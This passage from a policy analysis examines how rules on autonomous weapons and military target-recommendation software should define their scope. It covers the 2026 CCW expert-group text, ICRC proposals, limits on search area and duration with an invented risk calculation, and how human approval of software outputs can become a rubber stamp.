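| Patriot, manual mode | Depends on the software installed | No, the crew orders each launch | Whether to shoot down an aircraft or missile |
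| Patriot, auto-fire mode | Depends on the software installed | Yes, unless the crew stops it | Carries out a decision to fire on whatever meets set criteria |
| Loitering munition | Depends on the model | Yes if it finds its own target, no if an operator picks it | Whether to strike a vehicle, radar or person |
| Target-ranking tool with officer approval | Yes | No | Whom or what to attack |
| Language model drafting strike plans | Yes | No | Which targets to hit, with what and in what order |
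| Classifier in nuclear early warning | Yes | No | Whether to launch nuclear weapons |

The technique test covers the ranking tool, the language model and the early-warning classifier. It excludes most mines, and it may exclude a munition like the Harpy, which needs only a stored library of radar signals. The test also covers many systems that nobody wants in a rule on the use of force, such as software that predicts when a lorry will need new brakes.

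A drafter who uses this test must also define AI, and definitions differ. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts one from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under which an AI system can generate outputs for objectives that people set, learn from data and improve its own behaviour. The paper rejects a standard textbook's definition of AI as agents that "do the right thing", partly because it would arguably cover a toaster. Floridi's definition could exclude some military systems. Engineers often freeze a target-recognition model before they deliver it, so that it learns nothing more in the field, and its manufacturer could argue that it no longer meets the definition.

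There is still a reason to ask which technique a system uses. Commenting on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its study by Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC explains that systems built on machine learning are more likely to fail in ways that nobody can anticipate in testing. Errors can also cascade from one function to the next, and an enemy can trick a model without its operators noticing. These risks are a good reason to test such systems differently, but a weaker reason to exempt other systems from the rule, since a system with a crude sensor can also kill the wrong person.

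The function test covers the mine, the Patriot in auto-fire mode and any loitering munition that finds its own target. It excludes all three software systems, including the early-warning classifier, whose mistakes could do more harm than those of any other system in the table. Because a president and several officers stand between that classifier and a launch, the test treats it the same as software with no military use.

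The consequence test can cover all seven, but it needs a cut-off, because a weather forecast also feeds into the decision to bomb. Covering only software that recommends an attack would be too narrow. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three things that decision-support systems do: they indicate relevant information, predict what may happen and recommend actions. The early-warning classifier does only the first, so the rule would miss it: it reports a launch but recommends nothing. A better cut-off would include any output that singles out a person or object for attack, or that reports an event to which commanders would respond with force.

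Another difficulty with the mine is that states already have rules for some of these systems. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a protocol on mines, which states could write without a theory of autonomy. The overlap between general and special rules also affected the expert group's drafting. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair removed a reference to technology from one paragraph of the draft the day before the group finished, because some rules apply only to specific weapons.

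### Why the Patriot changes category

A Patriot battery fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them and works out which ones threaten the area the battery defends. In manual mode, the crew must order each launch. In auto-fire mode, the computer launches at objects that meet its criteria unless the crew intervenes. Armies want auto-fire because a ballistic missile can leave a crew very little time to act.

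When a soldier selects auto-fire, the radar, software and missiles stay the same, so the technique test gives the same result in both modes. The consequence test also gives the same result, or nearly the same, because mistaking an airliner for a missile is equally grave in either mode. Under the function test, however, the battery is an autonomous weapon only while auto-fire is selected.

A commander's orders affect human control as much as a system's settings do. Suppose a commander tells the crew of a battery in manual mode to fire at once on everything the computer labels a ballistic missile. The crew presses the button each time, but the computer selects the targets. Suppose another commander allows auto-fire for ten minutes in one sector, after checking that no friendly or civilian aircraft will enter it. The computer launches by itself, but people have judged the situation more carefully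 than in the manual battery. A function test based only on the setting would still cover the second battery and exempt the first.

A drafter could cover the battery at all times because it has an automatic mode. This is simple for purchasers and inspectors, but it would subject a crew that chooses each target to limits meant for machines that choose targets themselves. Covering the battery only while it is in auto-fire fits the risk more closely, but it may then move in and out of coverage several times a day, and nobody can check compliance without a record of each change. It seems best to cover the battery at all times and attach the strictest duties to the decision to switch to auto-fire. The person who enables auto-fire is making a targeting decision in advance, and a rule can specify what that person must know and which limits to set.

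The same reasoning applies to drones that lose contact with their operators. Wood and colleagues distinguish "last mile targeting", in which a weapon with limited autonomy completes an attack by itself, from the use of AI to control a weapon that is autonomous throughout. A drone that continues towards the tank its operator chose carries out a human choice. If that tank has gone and the drone is programmed to look for another, it moves into the second category during the flight. Enemy jamming may have caused this change without anyone on the drone's own side changing a setting.

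### The definition in the 2026 expert-group text

Paragraph 25 of the expert group's final report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, contains what the chair called a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed. Infocom, a Greek news site, quoted the core of the text, which, translated back into English, describes "one or more" weapons that can operate together to "identify, select and strike a target with the use of force, without human intervention".

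A translated news report cannot settle arguments about exact wording, but the chair's earlier English draft had nearly the same core. Sari (2026) quotes that draft in the working paper behind his Lieber Institute article. The draft describes weapons and "functionally integrated technological components that can identify, select, and engage a target", with the condition "without intervention by a human operating the system". The chair explained several of the remaining details on the night of adoption.

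According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rule by calling a weapon a surveillance drone that happens to carry a warhead. Ireland had opposed wording based on design because it saw another loophole in such wording.

The opening words seem to cover a Patriot battery with an auto-fire mode even while its crew orders every launch, because the battery is still capable of attacking without human intervention. A later sentence seems to exclude the battery if the crew has chosen the specific target. The chair asked states to read the two together, but he did not say whether the exclusion applies to the equipment itself or only to that particular use of it. New Zealand had argued for the narrower reading, so that nobody could treat such systems or uses as exempt from safeguards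 that would otherwise apply.

Each verb in a definition adds a condition that a system must meet, so a longer list of verbs can narrow the definition. The draft that the group discussed in September 2025 required only that a system could "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that the word "identify" was among the most debated issues of the session. If the definition includes "identify", a government could claim that it doesn't cover the Harpy, because the users who supply its library of radar signals have identified the target and the weapon only finds it. By December 2025 the chair had restored "identify" and, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains, added a subparagraph to address the concern that the word would narrow the scope.

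The extra verbs may also exclude the simplest machines. A mine that explodes under anything heavy enough attacks without human intervention, but it arguably does not identify or select a target. A mine that compares a passing vehicle's sound and vibration with a stored profile does both. If that reading is right, the text excludes the cruder mine because it discriminates less between targets.

**Targets that people have already chosen.** The added subparagraph keeps a weapon in scope if people have decided only on a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The weapon falls out of scope if the people responsible for the attack have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that a specific group means something like a particular formation that those people have identified themselves. A munition is therefore covered if a commander sends it to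 look for enemy tanks, which are a class of target, but probably not if the commander sends it against the six tanks that a scout has just reported in an orchard, which are a specific group.

Several delegations were uneasy about this exclusion, according to the United Nations transcript of an earlier session that week. Bangladesh wanted the words "group of specific targets", because a "specific group" might still let the machine pick individual targets within a broader category. Ireland objected that the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. After two hours, the tanks may have left the orchard and a farmer's tractors may have taken their place. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. One delegation replied, in another United Nations transcript, that what matters is who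 determines the target, not exactly when the weapon acts on that choice. The understanding the chair recorded covers who chose the targets but sets no limit on how old that choice may be.

**Force and lethality.** South Korea suggested adding "lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the opening sentence of the definition. Panama objected to limiting the definition to weapons that kill, since humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and civilian objects from attack. New Zealand pointed out that not every use of a lethal weapon causes a death. The wording that Infocom quotes refers to force in general, and the chair said that a separate subparagraph on effects covers any use of a system with the stated capability. A Harpy that destroys an unattended radar therefore appears to be covered. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025) had argued for this result, reasoning that lethality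 is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it.

The phrase "one or more" in the definition means that several weapons working together count as one weapon system. For example, three drones might share a network. The first carries a camera and recognises vehicles, the second carries a computer that assigns targets, and the third carries only explosives and a receiver. None of them can identify, select and attack a target alone, so a definition that took each drone separately would cover none of them. An army could then avoid the rules by spreading the functions across enough machines.

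Which systems the rule covers then depends largely on how closely the parts must be connected. The United States proposed replacing "functionally integrated" with wording about integrated functions that enable the system to act. New Zealand was flexible about the phrase, provided it meant that the weapons and components operate together to identify, select and engage targets. On that reading, a component can be on the ground. If target-ranking software at a headquarters sends coordinates straight to a launcher, which fires without anyone's approval, the software is part of an autonomous weapon system. If an officer must approve the strike before the launcher fires, the same software is decision support and falls outside the text.

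The group did not present any of this as final. Türkiye recorded that it regards the characterisation as descriptive and not as limiting future understandings, and Ireland had said it was futile to seek watertight language before negotiations. Leaving the wording open is reasonable for a working text. Stop Killer Robots argued for a broad scope at this stage so that states could write both prohibitions and lighter obligations within it. A broad scope need not mean banning every system it covers.

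### Naming each system, and the risk of relabelling

Wood and colleagues make the strongest recent case against using large categories. They want regulators to name a particular type of system and its use instead of debating "AI". Their evidence is a rough inventory of what armed forces call AI, which includes intelligence processing, target nomination, single autonomous weapons, swarms, logistics, the development of tactics and office administration. Each raises different difficulties, so a sound criticism of one may be irrelevant to another. They also cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have too many different uses for anyone to approve or reject the technology as a whole.

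Two of their examples show how much systems can differ even within intelligence processing. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and social media, uses machine learning to detect objects in that data, and lets users ask questions in ordinary language. Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, matches faces against a collection that the company says includes 2 billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues note that it is unclear how reliable Clearview's system is and whether it can legally gather pictures from the internet. A useful rule for MetaConstellation would deal with errors that pass from one source into the combined picture, while a rule for Clearview would deal with mistaking one person for another.

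This defeats the technique test as a way of deciding what a rule on force should cover. It weakens the function and consequence tests less, since they already separate an office chatbot from a weapon. Wood and colleagues also limit their own proposal by conceding that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of use usually matter far more. They set this aside for reasons of length, but a drafter has to address it, because a list of systems would contain one entry for the Patriot. The earlier comparison of the two commanders shows that this entry would settle little about whether a particular use is permissible.

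The main objection to narrow categories is that a government can avoid them by adding a nominal approval step to a weapon and calling the result decision support. The ICRC calls this kind of approval a "rubber stamp" and describes how it can arise even when no one intends to evade a rule. Software merges steps that analysts used to perform separately, each with its own human check. The person at the end can then only accept or refuse the whole plan, which amounts to deciding whether to trust the system.

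The capability wording in the 2026 text prevents only some of this. It covers a weapon whose operators can switch off its approval step, since the weapon can still attack without their approval. It doesn't cover a weapon that cannot fire until someone presses a key, even if that person never looks at the screen. The exclusion for targets that people "have themselves determined" is more promising, because a person who accepts a list in bulk arguably hasn't determined the targets. But someone would have to argue this for each case, probably after the attack.

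Companies can also avoid rules that cover broad categories by relabelling their products. They can describe AI as statistics, or sell targeting software as an "intelligence" tool that lists addresses. One better defence is to count an approval as human intervention only if the person had the information, time and authority to refuse. The ICRC similarly says that users need to scrutinise the available information independently and keep the practical ability to disregard an output. However, nobody could classify a system with certainty when buying it, because its category would depend on how a unit used it.

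The other defence is to put demanding duties on systems on both sides of the line, so that an army gains little by relabelling a weapon. Different kinds of system must then share some rules, but the detailed rules can differ.

### Nuclear decisions and detention

Nuclear command is the main area in which states have begun to base a rule on the consequences of a decision. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers that decision whatever kind of system or technique is involved, so it would rule out a simple mechanical trigger as well as a neural network.

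A commitment that mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover the systems that inform that decision. A president who orders a launch because a classifier has falsely reported an attack has still kept human control in this narrow sense. Amoroso and colleagues argue in their work on early warning that there may be too little time to check the report. The United States' 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* goes further and promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" brings the early-warning classifier into scope, although a person in the loop may still be unable to tell that the classifier is wrong.

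The UN General Assembly has since backed a resolution, led by Mexico, on integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Okdiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) reports a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. That count comes from a news site, not the Assembly's voting record. Such resolutions do not bind states, yet the number of abstentions suggests that many governments still had reservations.

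The resolution combines two tests: it singles out nuclear command because the consequences are so grave, and then addresses AI within that field. According to Okdiario, Mexico's foreign ministry was concerned about programming mistakes, cyber failures and autonomous behaviour. The first two can affect any software. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, built without modern machine learning, falsely reported American missile launches. A rule confined to AI therefore leaves out dangers that a rule about the decision to use nuclear weapons would include.

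Consequence works well as a test for nuclear systems partly because nuclear use is a single, recognisable decision made by very few people, so governments can list the systems that inform it. Conventional targeting involves thousands of decisions by people of many ranks, and software output may pass through several offices before anyone attacks. Someone drafting a rule for conventional targeting can use the same test but will need to specify more exactly which outputs the rule covers.

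A rule on targeting leaves out detention. The ICRC lists decisions on whom to detain, and for how long, among the possible military uses of decision-support software. This use need not involve a weapon, so the function test excludes the software completely, and a duty to judge the lawfulness of an attack does not cover it either. Yet a false match could put someone in a camp for months, and in some conflicts armed forces detain large numbers of people based on intelligence that the detainees cannot see.

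The same software may serve both purposes. Suppose a program scores men in a district by how closely their movements resemble those of known fighters. The men on its list may be arrested if the list goes to a patrol, or killed if it goes to an air-operations centre. The program changes category, as the Patriot did, but here the change depends on who receives the output. A consequence test can take that into account, whereas a licence granted to the software as an "intelligence tool" cannot.

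Decisions to detain and decisions to strike should not have identical requirements. An officer who discovers a mistake can release a detainee, and the law of occupation requires periodic review of the internment of civilians. Later correction cannot help someone killed in a strike. Even so, the prospect of review does not excuse a careless decision to detain, particularly if each reviewer sees the same score that led to the arrest.

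### What people in nine countries distinguish

Public opinion could also help decide which systems a rule should cover. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their plan before the polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026. Respondents rated their support for military AI at three levels of automation (decision support, systems with a human in the loop and autonomous systems), each in a lethal and a non-lethal version.

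Support was consistently higher for non-lethal than for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Apart from that, people seemed to make few distinctions among the six uses. The best predictor of support across all of them was whether people thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by how hawkish they were. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force.

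Contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity, perhaps because they fear what others will do with it. The survey measured associations, so it cannot show whether this is the reason.

The findings give some political support to a special rule for weapons that kill without further human input. People in rival states liked this use least of six, and it is roughly the one that the expert group defined. But the ranking does not show whether most people want to ban it or how strict the limits should be.

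The survey is a poor guide to regulating decision support. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that most people have little direct experience of military technology and rely on mental shortcuts. When asked about software that helps a commander, people probably picture the commander making the decision, and may not imagine a reviewer with a long list of names and a few seconds for each. Their greater support for such software may therefore reflect an assumption about the human role that is false in practice. Public opinion also cannot determine whether a use complies with humanitarian law. And if attitudes to military AI follow attitudes to AI in everyday life, a rule based on polls could come to cover different systems because people's feelings about chatbots had changed.

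### Putting the tests into a scope clause

The tests can do different jobs within one text. Consequence suits the common duty of judgement, because that duty has to reach software as well as weapons. Function suits limits on time, area and targets, which make sense only for a machine that will attack by itself. Technique can decide which tests engineers must run. Wording for the first two might read:

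The duty of judgement applies to any system that singles out a person or object for attack, reports an event to which commanders would respond with force, or carries out an attack. The limits on autonomous weapons apply to any weapon, or combination of weapons and other components, that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. A person's approval counts as intervention only if they have the information, time and authority to refuse.

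Under this wording, the duty of judgement covers the ranking tool and the early-warning classifier. It also covers the language model when it proposes targets, but not when it only formats an approved plan. The limits on autonomous weapons cover none of these systems. The Patriot falls under the duty in both modes. It also falls under the weapon limits in both modes, because the clause classifies systems by capability, so the drafter would have to state which limits apply only once the crew enables auto-fire. States might exempt mines from those limits and leave them to the existing protocol. Detention would need its own sentence, since it involves no decision to attack.

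The last sentence of the clause would also change how armies use the ranking tool. If the tool sends approved targets straight to a launcher and its reviewers have no real chance to refuse, the clause would count the tool and launcher together as an autonomous weapon. The army would then have to limit where and for how long the two operate together, or give the reviewers more time.

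## Setting limits for weapons that select and attack targets

Before activating a weapon that finds its own targets, an officer has to assess every strike it might make. The officer makes this judgement once, but it has to stay correct until the attack ends.

Even a careful judgement can turn out wrong. The weapon may mistake a farm lorry for a rocket launcher. An object may lose its military character, as a bus does once the soldiers have got off. Or the weapon may correctly identify a launcher just as a column of refugees passes, so a strike that would have been proportionate an hour earlier no longer is. Limits on the weapon's use reduce these dangers, but each limit helps with only some of them.

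### What each limit does

Restricting the types of target helps most with changes in a target's status. A tank or an air-defence radar stays military whatever happens during the weapon's flight, so the officer's judgement about it still holds when the weapon strikes. But the restriction does not stop the weapon from mistaking something else for a tank, or protect civilians who have walked up to a real one.

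A smaller search area contains fewer civilian objects that the weapon could mistake for its target, and staff can study it more closely before launch. A shorter mission leaves less time for circumstances to change. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if the weapon is misidentifying targets, and lets people check the first results before authorising more. Limits on the situations of use exclude conditions in which nobody can predict the weapon's behaviour well, such as a crowded town or weather in which engineers have not tested the sensor.

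Supervision and deactivation let people correct the judgement after launch, but only if the supervisor has current information and a radio link that the enemy has not jammed. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall would satisfy the provision if it disarmed itself at the end of its mission. This would protect anyone who found the weapon later, but it would not let people stop an attack already under way.

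All of these limits fail if the weapon can change them. A weapon that found no target might widen its search or lower the confidence required for an attack, and the resulting attack would not be the one the officer approved. The December draft called for states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

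### A worked example

Suppose a weapon searches 50 square kilometres for a rocket launcher mounted on a lorry. The area holds on average 0.2 civilian lorries per square kilometre that resemble the launcher, so the weapon meets 50 × 0.2 = 10 of them on average. It mistakes each one for the launcher with a probability of 2 per cent. (All these figures are invented.) If it meets exactly ten, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is

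1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18 per cent.

If the officer halves the area, the weapon encounters five lorries on average. With exactly five, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. Both results barely change if the number of lorries varies randomly around its average.

The calculation assumes that the weapon inspects each lorry once, attacks whatever it identifies as the launcher, and carries enough munitions to keep attacking. It also assumes that no lorries enter or leave, that the error rate is the same for every lorry, and that a mistake about one lorry does not make a mistake about the next more likely.

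A time limit can matter as much as a limit on area. If the mission lasts a second hour and ten more such lorries drive in, the chance of a wrongful attack rises to 33 per cent. In the one-hour mission, a supervisor who stops half of the mistaken attacks lowers the chance to about 10 per cent, as halving the area did.

A weapon with a single warhead can make only one wrongful attack, but the chance of that attack is still 18 per cent if there is no launcher in the area. If there is one launcher, and the weapon always recognises it and encounters the eleven vehicles in random order, the chance is about 9 per cent, because the weapon often uses its warhead on the launcher first. The quality of pre-launch intelligence therefore affects the risk to civilians even when the weapon's accuracy stays the same.

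The assumption most likely to be false is that errors are independent, because one flaw in a recognition model affects every object that triggers it. Suppose all ten lorries are the same make, and the weapon has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking all of them for targets and otherwise mistakes none. The chance of any wrongful attack falls from 18 per cent to 2 per cent, but a failure means attacks on ten civilian lorries. The average number of wrongful attacks per mission stays at 0.2. Halving the area now leaves the chance of failure unchanged but cuts the number of lorries attacked from ten to five, and capping the mission at one attack cuts it to one.

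Errors can also cluster in particular conditions. Suppose the weapon makes mistakes only in fresh snow, which lies on one day in ten, and that on those days it mistakes 20 per cent of lorries for targets. Tests spread evenly over the year would give an average error rate of 2 per cent. On a snowy day, however, the chance of at least one wrongful attack among ten lorries is 89 per cent. Halving the area, and with it the number of lorries, only lowers that chance to 67 per cent, while an order not to launch in snow removes the risk. To choose between these limits, an officer needs to know when the weapon fails as well as its average error rate.

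Humanitarian law sets no percentage above which such an attack becomes unlawful, and a mistaken strike does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. The calculation still helps in judging precautions. If intelligence places the launcher in the northern half of the area, also searching the southern half doubles the expected number of mistakes for little military gain, and the officer would struggle to explain why a smaller search was not feasible.

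### The ICRC's two tiers

In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the officer's need to judge an attack in advance, which is impossible if its effects are unforeseeable. Setting a perimeter helps only if the weapon reliably stays inside it. The ICRC is particularly concerned about non-deterministic AI, which can give different outputs for the same input, but that property alone would be a poor legal test. A system with some randomness may have a stable error rate that engineers know well, while a deterministic one may fail badly on an image unlike any in its training data. The December draft had a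 better test, which prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.

The ICRC told the expert group that it could hardly envisage realistic combat situations in which using weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of violations. Soldiers gain protection the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and the weapon would have to detect that change. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The argument from surrender and injury is stronger because it concerns something these weapons in particular do badly, whereas police forces and criminals can also misuse drones that people steer.

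The ICRC's proposed wording would ban weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, and weapons whose target profile represents people. A weapon that targets tanks would remain lawful even though it kills the crew. Armies might object that the ban would also cover a weapon that defends an isolated post against infantry at night, with no civilians for miles. The ICRC can answer that wounded soldiers are likely to lie in front of such a post.

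For the weapons that remain lawful, the ICRC wants to limit targets to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would prevent some militarily useful attacks. An autonomous weapon could not search for supply lorries or attack a school that the enemy has turned into a headquarters, although a person could lawfully attack either after checking its current use. Other limits would still be necessary. The rocket launcher in the example is military by nature, but the weapon searching for it still had an 18 per cent chance of hitting a civilian lorry.

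### What the expert group kept and removed

The expert group's text also combines prohibitions with restrictions. Several of the provisions that would matter most to an officer changed during 2026. The July entries in the table below come from the ICRC working paper and from what Human Rights Watch told the group on 1 September. The entries for the adopted text rely on later accounts by Human Rights Watch, delegates and the press.

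| Provision | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use only against military objects | Yes | No | No report that it returned |
| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | Yes | Yes | Accounts do not settle it |
| System may not change its own mission parameters | Yes, for significant changes | Yes | No, according to France |
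| Deactivation or self-neutralisation | Yes | Yes | Accounts do not settle it |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No | Yes | No |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human verification of targets chosen by AI | No | Not in either account | No, according to press reports |

The text also lost a provision on production at the last session. The December draft provided that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair dropped the corresponding paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

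A weapon is predictable if people can foresee what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it does so consistently. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what happened, and explainable if people can understand why. None of these terms appeared in the December draft. By July, the ICRC reports, paragraph 39(c) required all four qualities, and the ICRC thought that paragraph helped make the ban on indiscriminate attacks workable. On 3 September, the chair tried to keep the terms by adding an explanation of each. Human Rights Watch lists all four among the references missing from the final version.

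A week later, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair described what remained as a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This standard is weaker because a weapon that misidentifies one in five lorries in snow could meet it, as long as an officer can understand that it does so. Existing law still imposes a duty to limit an attack's effects, but the text no longer requires engineers to build a weapon whose effects an officer can foresee.

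**Human verification of targets.** The evidence for this deletion is weaker. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a news-agency summary of a *Washington Post* report, describes the removal of a provision under which people would have reviewed AI-identified military targets before an attack. The *Post* cited documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026) repeats the claim but relies on the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

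Human Rights Watch does not include the provision in its list of deletions, and did not mention it on 1 September when listing the parts of the paragraph on human control that it wanted to keep. The December draft had no such clause either. Its closest measure was to ensure that a human assesses legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. The *Post* may have seen a clause that was added late, or it may have described this broader measure in simpler words.

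If a person had to verify each target before the weapon attacked it, the weapon would no longer act without human intervention and would fall outside the group's own definition. Such a clause would in effect ban autonomous attack, making limits on the number of autonomous attacks pointless. A duty to assess in advance what the weapon is likely to select is compatible with those limits. States that wanted to keep autonomous weapons had an obvious reason to remove a clause requiring verification of each target, but much less reason to remove one requiring advance assessment.

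On the afternoon of 4 September, the draft still had a provision on weapons changing their own missions. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. The following week, France listed limits on a system's modification of its mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. The provision therefore seems to have been removed or weakened during the final evening. It has received less attention than the words "predictable" and "reliable", but its loss may matter more in practice, because an officer's other settings have little effect if the weapon can change them.

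Accounts of the remaining limits conflict. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the text specifies how people exercise control and judgement and includes "relevant measures", and Italy's delegate said the measures put these concepts into concrete terms. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying judgement and control. All three could be right if the group kept a shorter list of measures. But none of them mentioned area, duration or the number of attacks, so a drafter should check the exact wording before citing the 2026 text as authority for such limits.

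### Why some states objected

Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. On the last day of the talks, Reuters reported that the two countries' opposition had put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). According to IANS, the *Post* found that their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the document, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left at the organisers' request. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number that many other countries had. Because the talks were closed, the reasons for particular deletions have to be inferred from what states said before and afterwards.

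One reason was legal accuracy. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of humanitarian law and saw no shared interpretation of them. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States told the same session that the text must state legal principles correctly and clearly mark anything that is not a legal principle. It added that states belong to different treaties and hold different legal views.

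Other participants thought this test was wrong. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that at the March session Pakistan asked states to judge the safeguards by whether they meet this century's challenges, whether or not the wording already appears in humanitarian law. The ICRC said the text should restate the law, but also clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures.

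The American objection is sound where the text claims to describe existing law, because a government that has not accepted a duty is entitled to object when a text calls it binding. But the group could have met the objection by listing predictability and reliability as measures that states should take in addition to their legal obligations, as the December draft had done with testing and training.

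The other reason was flexibility. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, summarises the American view that no single threshold suits every system, mission and threat. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city. The United States also argues that fixed standards would handicap its forces against adversaries who don't accept them. In March it rejected the term "human control" and, as Varella reports, proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

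This is a good argument against writing numbers into a treaty, since fifty square kilometres is a small patch of open sea but could contain a whole city. It is a much weaker argument against requiring commanders to choose the numbers. The December draft contained no figures. It called only for those responsible to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting targets, time, area and the number of attacks. A rule could require the person who decides on an attack to set each of these limits and record them, with reasons, before the weapon is activated, and the weapon would not be allowed to exceed them. A ship's crew and an infantry commander would then choose very different figures, and an inspector could later check both.

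Mako and Al-Thani themselves doubt that flexibility is enough. They warn that the American standard could become more formal than real in future conflicts unless the United States adds safeguards, including minimum review protocols and tiered control requirements for high-risk functions.

Russia opposes additional restrictions of any kind, so careful drafting would probably not satisfy it.

### Whether the same limits suit decision support

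Suppose an army installs the weapon's recognition model in a headquarters, where it sends possible launchers to an analyst instead of attacking them. Searching the same 50 square kilometres, the model produces an average of 0.2 false nominations, and a person must approve any strike before a lorry is hit. If the army extends the search to 5,000 square kilometres, the model examines about 1,000 similar lorries and produces about 20 false nominations. The danger then depends on how many nominations the analyst must check and how much time there is for each. A limit on the area searched would restrict useful surveillance without giving the analyst any more time.

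A means of deactivation would do even less, because the analyst would still have the list. The nearest equivalent to a cap on attacks is a cap on how many nominations one person reviews in a day, which is a rule about staff. A time limit transfers better, but it has to apply to the nomination rather than to how long the software has been running, since the launcher may have moved by the time an officer reads the report.

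The restrictions on targets also fit poorly with software that only nominates targets. Limiting it to military objectives by nature would prevent it from nominating a house that the enemy uses as a command post. The ICRC proposed this restriction for weapons because they attack without a person checking how the target is being used at the time, but a person can make that check when software nominates the house. A ban on nominating people would forbid software to do what intelligence staff have long done with paper files, even though humanitarian law permits attacks on enemy fighters. There may be good reasons to restrict such software, but they would have to come from how people use its output.

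Some of the provisions make sense for both. An analyst and an officer with a weapon both need a reliable model, and both need to know that it fails in snow. Software that lowers its own threshold for naming a target is dangerous in either setting. A common rule could therefore cover reliability, testing and changes to settings. If it also covered area, duration, number of attacks and deactivation, the wording would have to be something like "appropriate limits" to make sense for the analyst. A commander launching a weapon could then claim to have complied without setting any perimeter.

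## Setting requirements for software that recommends targets

An analyst who receives 20 false target nominations among the real ones can still prevent every wrongful attack, because a person must approve each strike. Rules for decision-support software have to protect the quality of that approval, which the software can greatly weaken even when a named person still approves every attack.

### How approval loses its substance

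Suppose software searches for fighters among the 10,000 men of a district. It marks men whose phone records and movements resemble those of known fighters, and an officer must approve each name before anyone attacks. In fact 100 of the men are fighters. (All these figures are invented.)

The officer sees on the screen only the men the software has marked and the data that led to each mark. The screen may not show that one of them drives an ambulance, which would explain why he visits the same addresses as wounded fighters. The officer can remove any name but would then have no reason to remove his. An analyst who builds a case by hand collects evidence for and against a suspicion, whereas the officer starts with a finished case and has to look for a flaw in it.

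The order of the list also influences the officer. Each rank combines several assessments, such as how strong the evidence is, how senior the man seems and how easily an aircraft could reach him. Engineers may have set the weight of each assessment months earlier. An officer who sees a name at the top may assume that the evidence is strong, when the man is there mainly because he seems senior.

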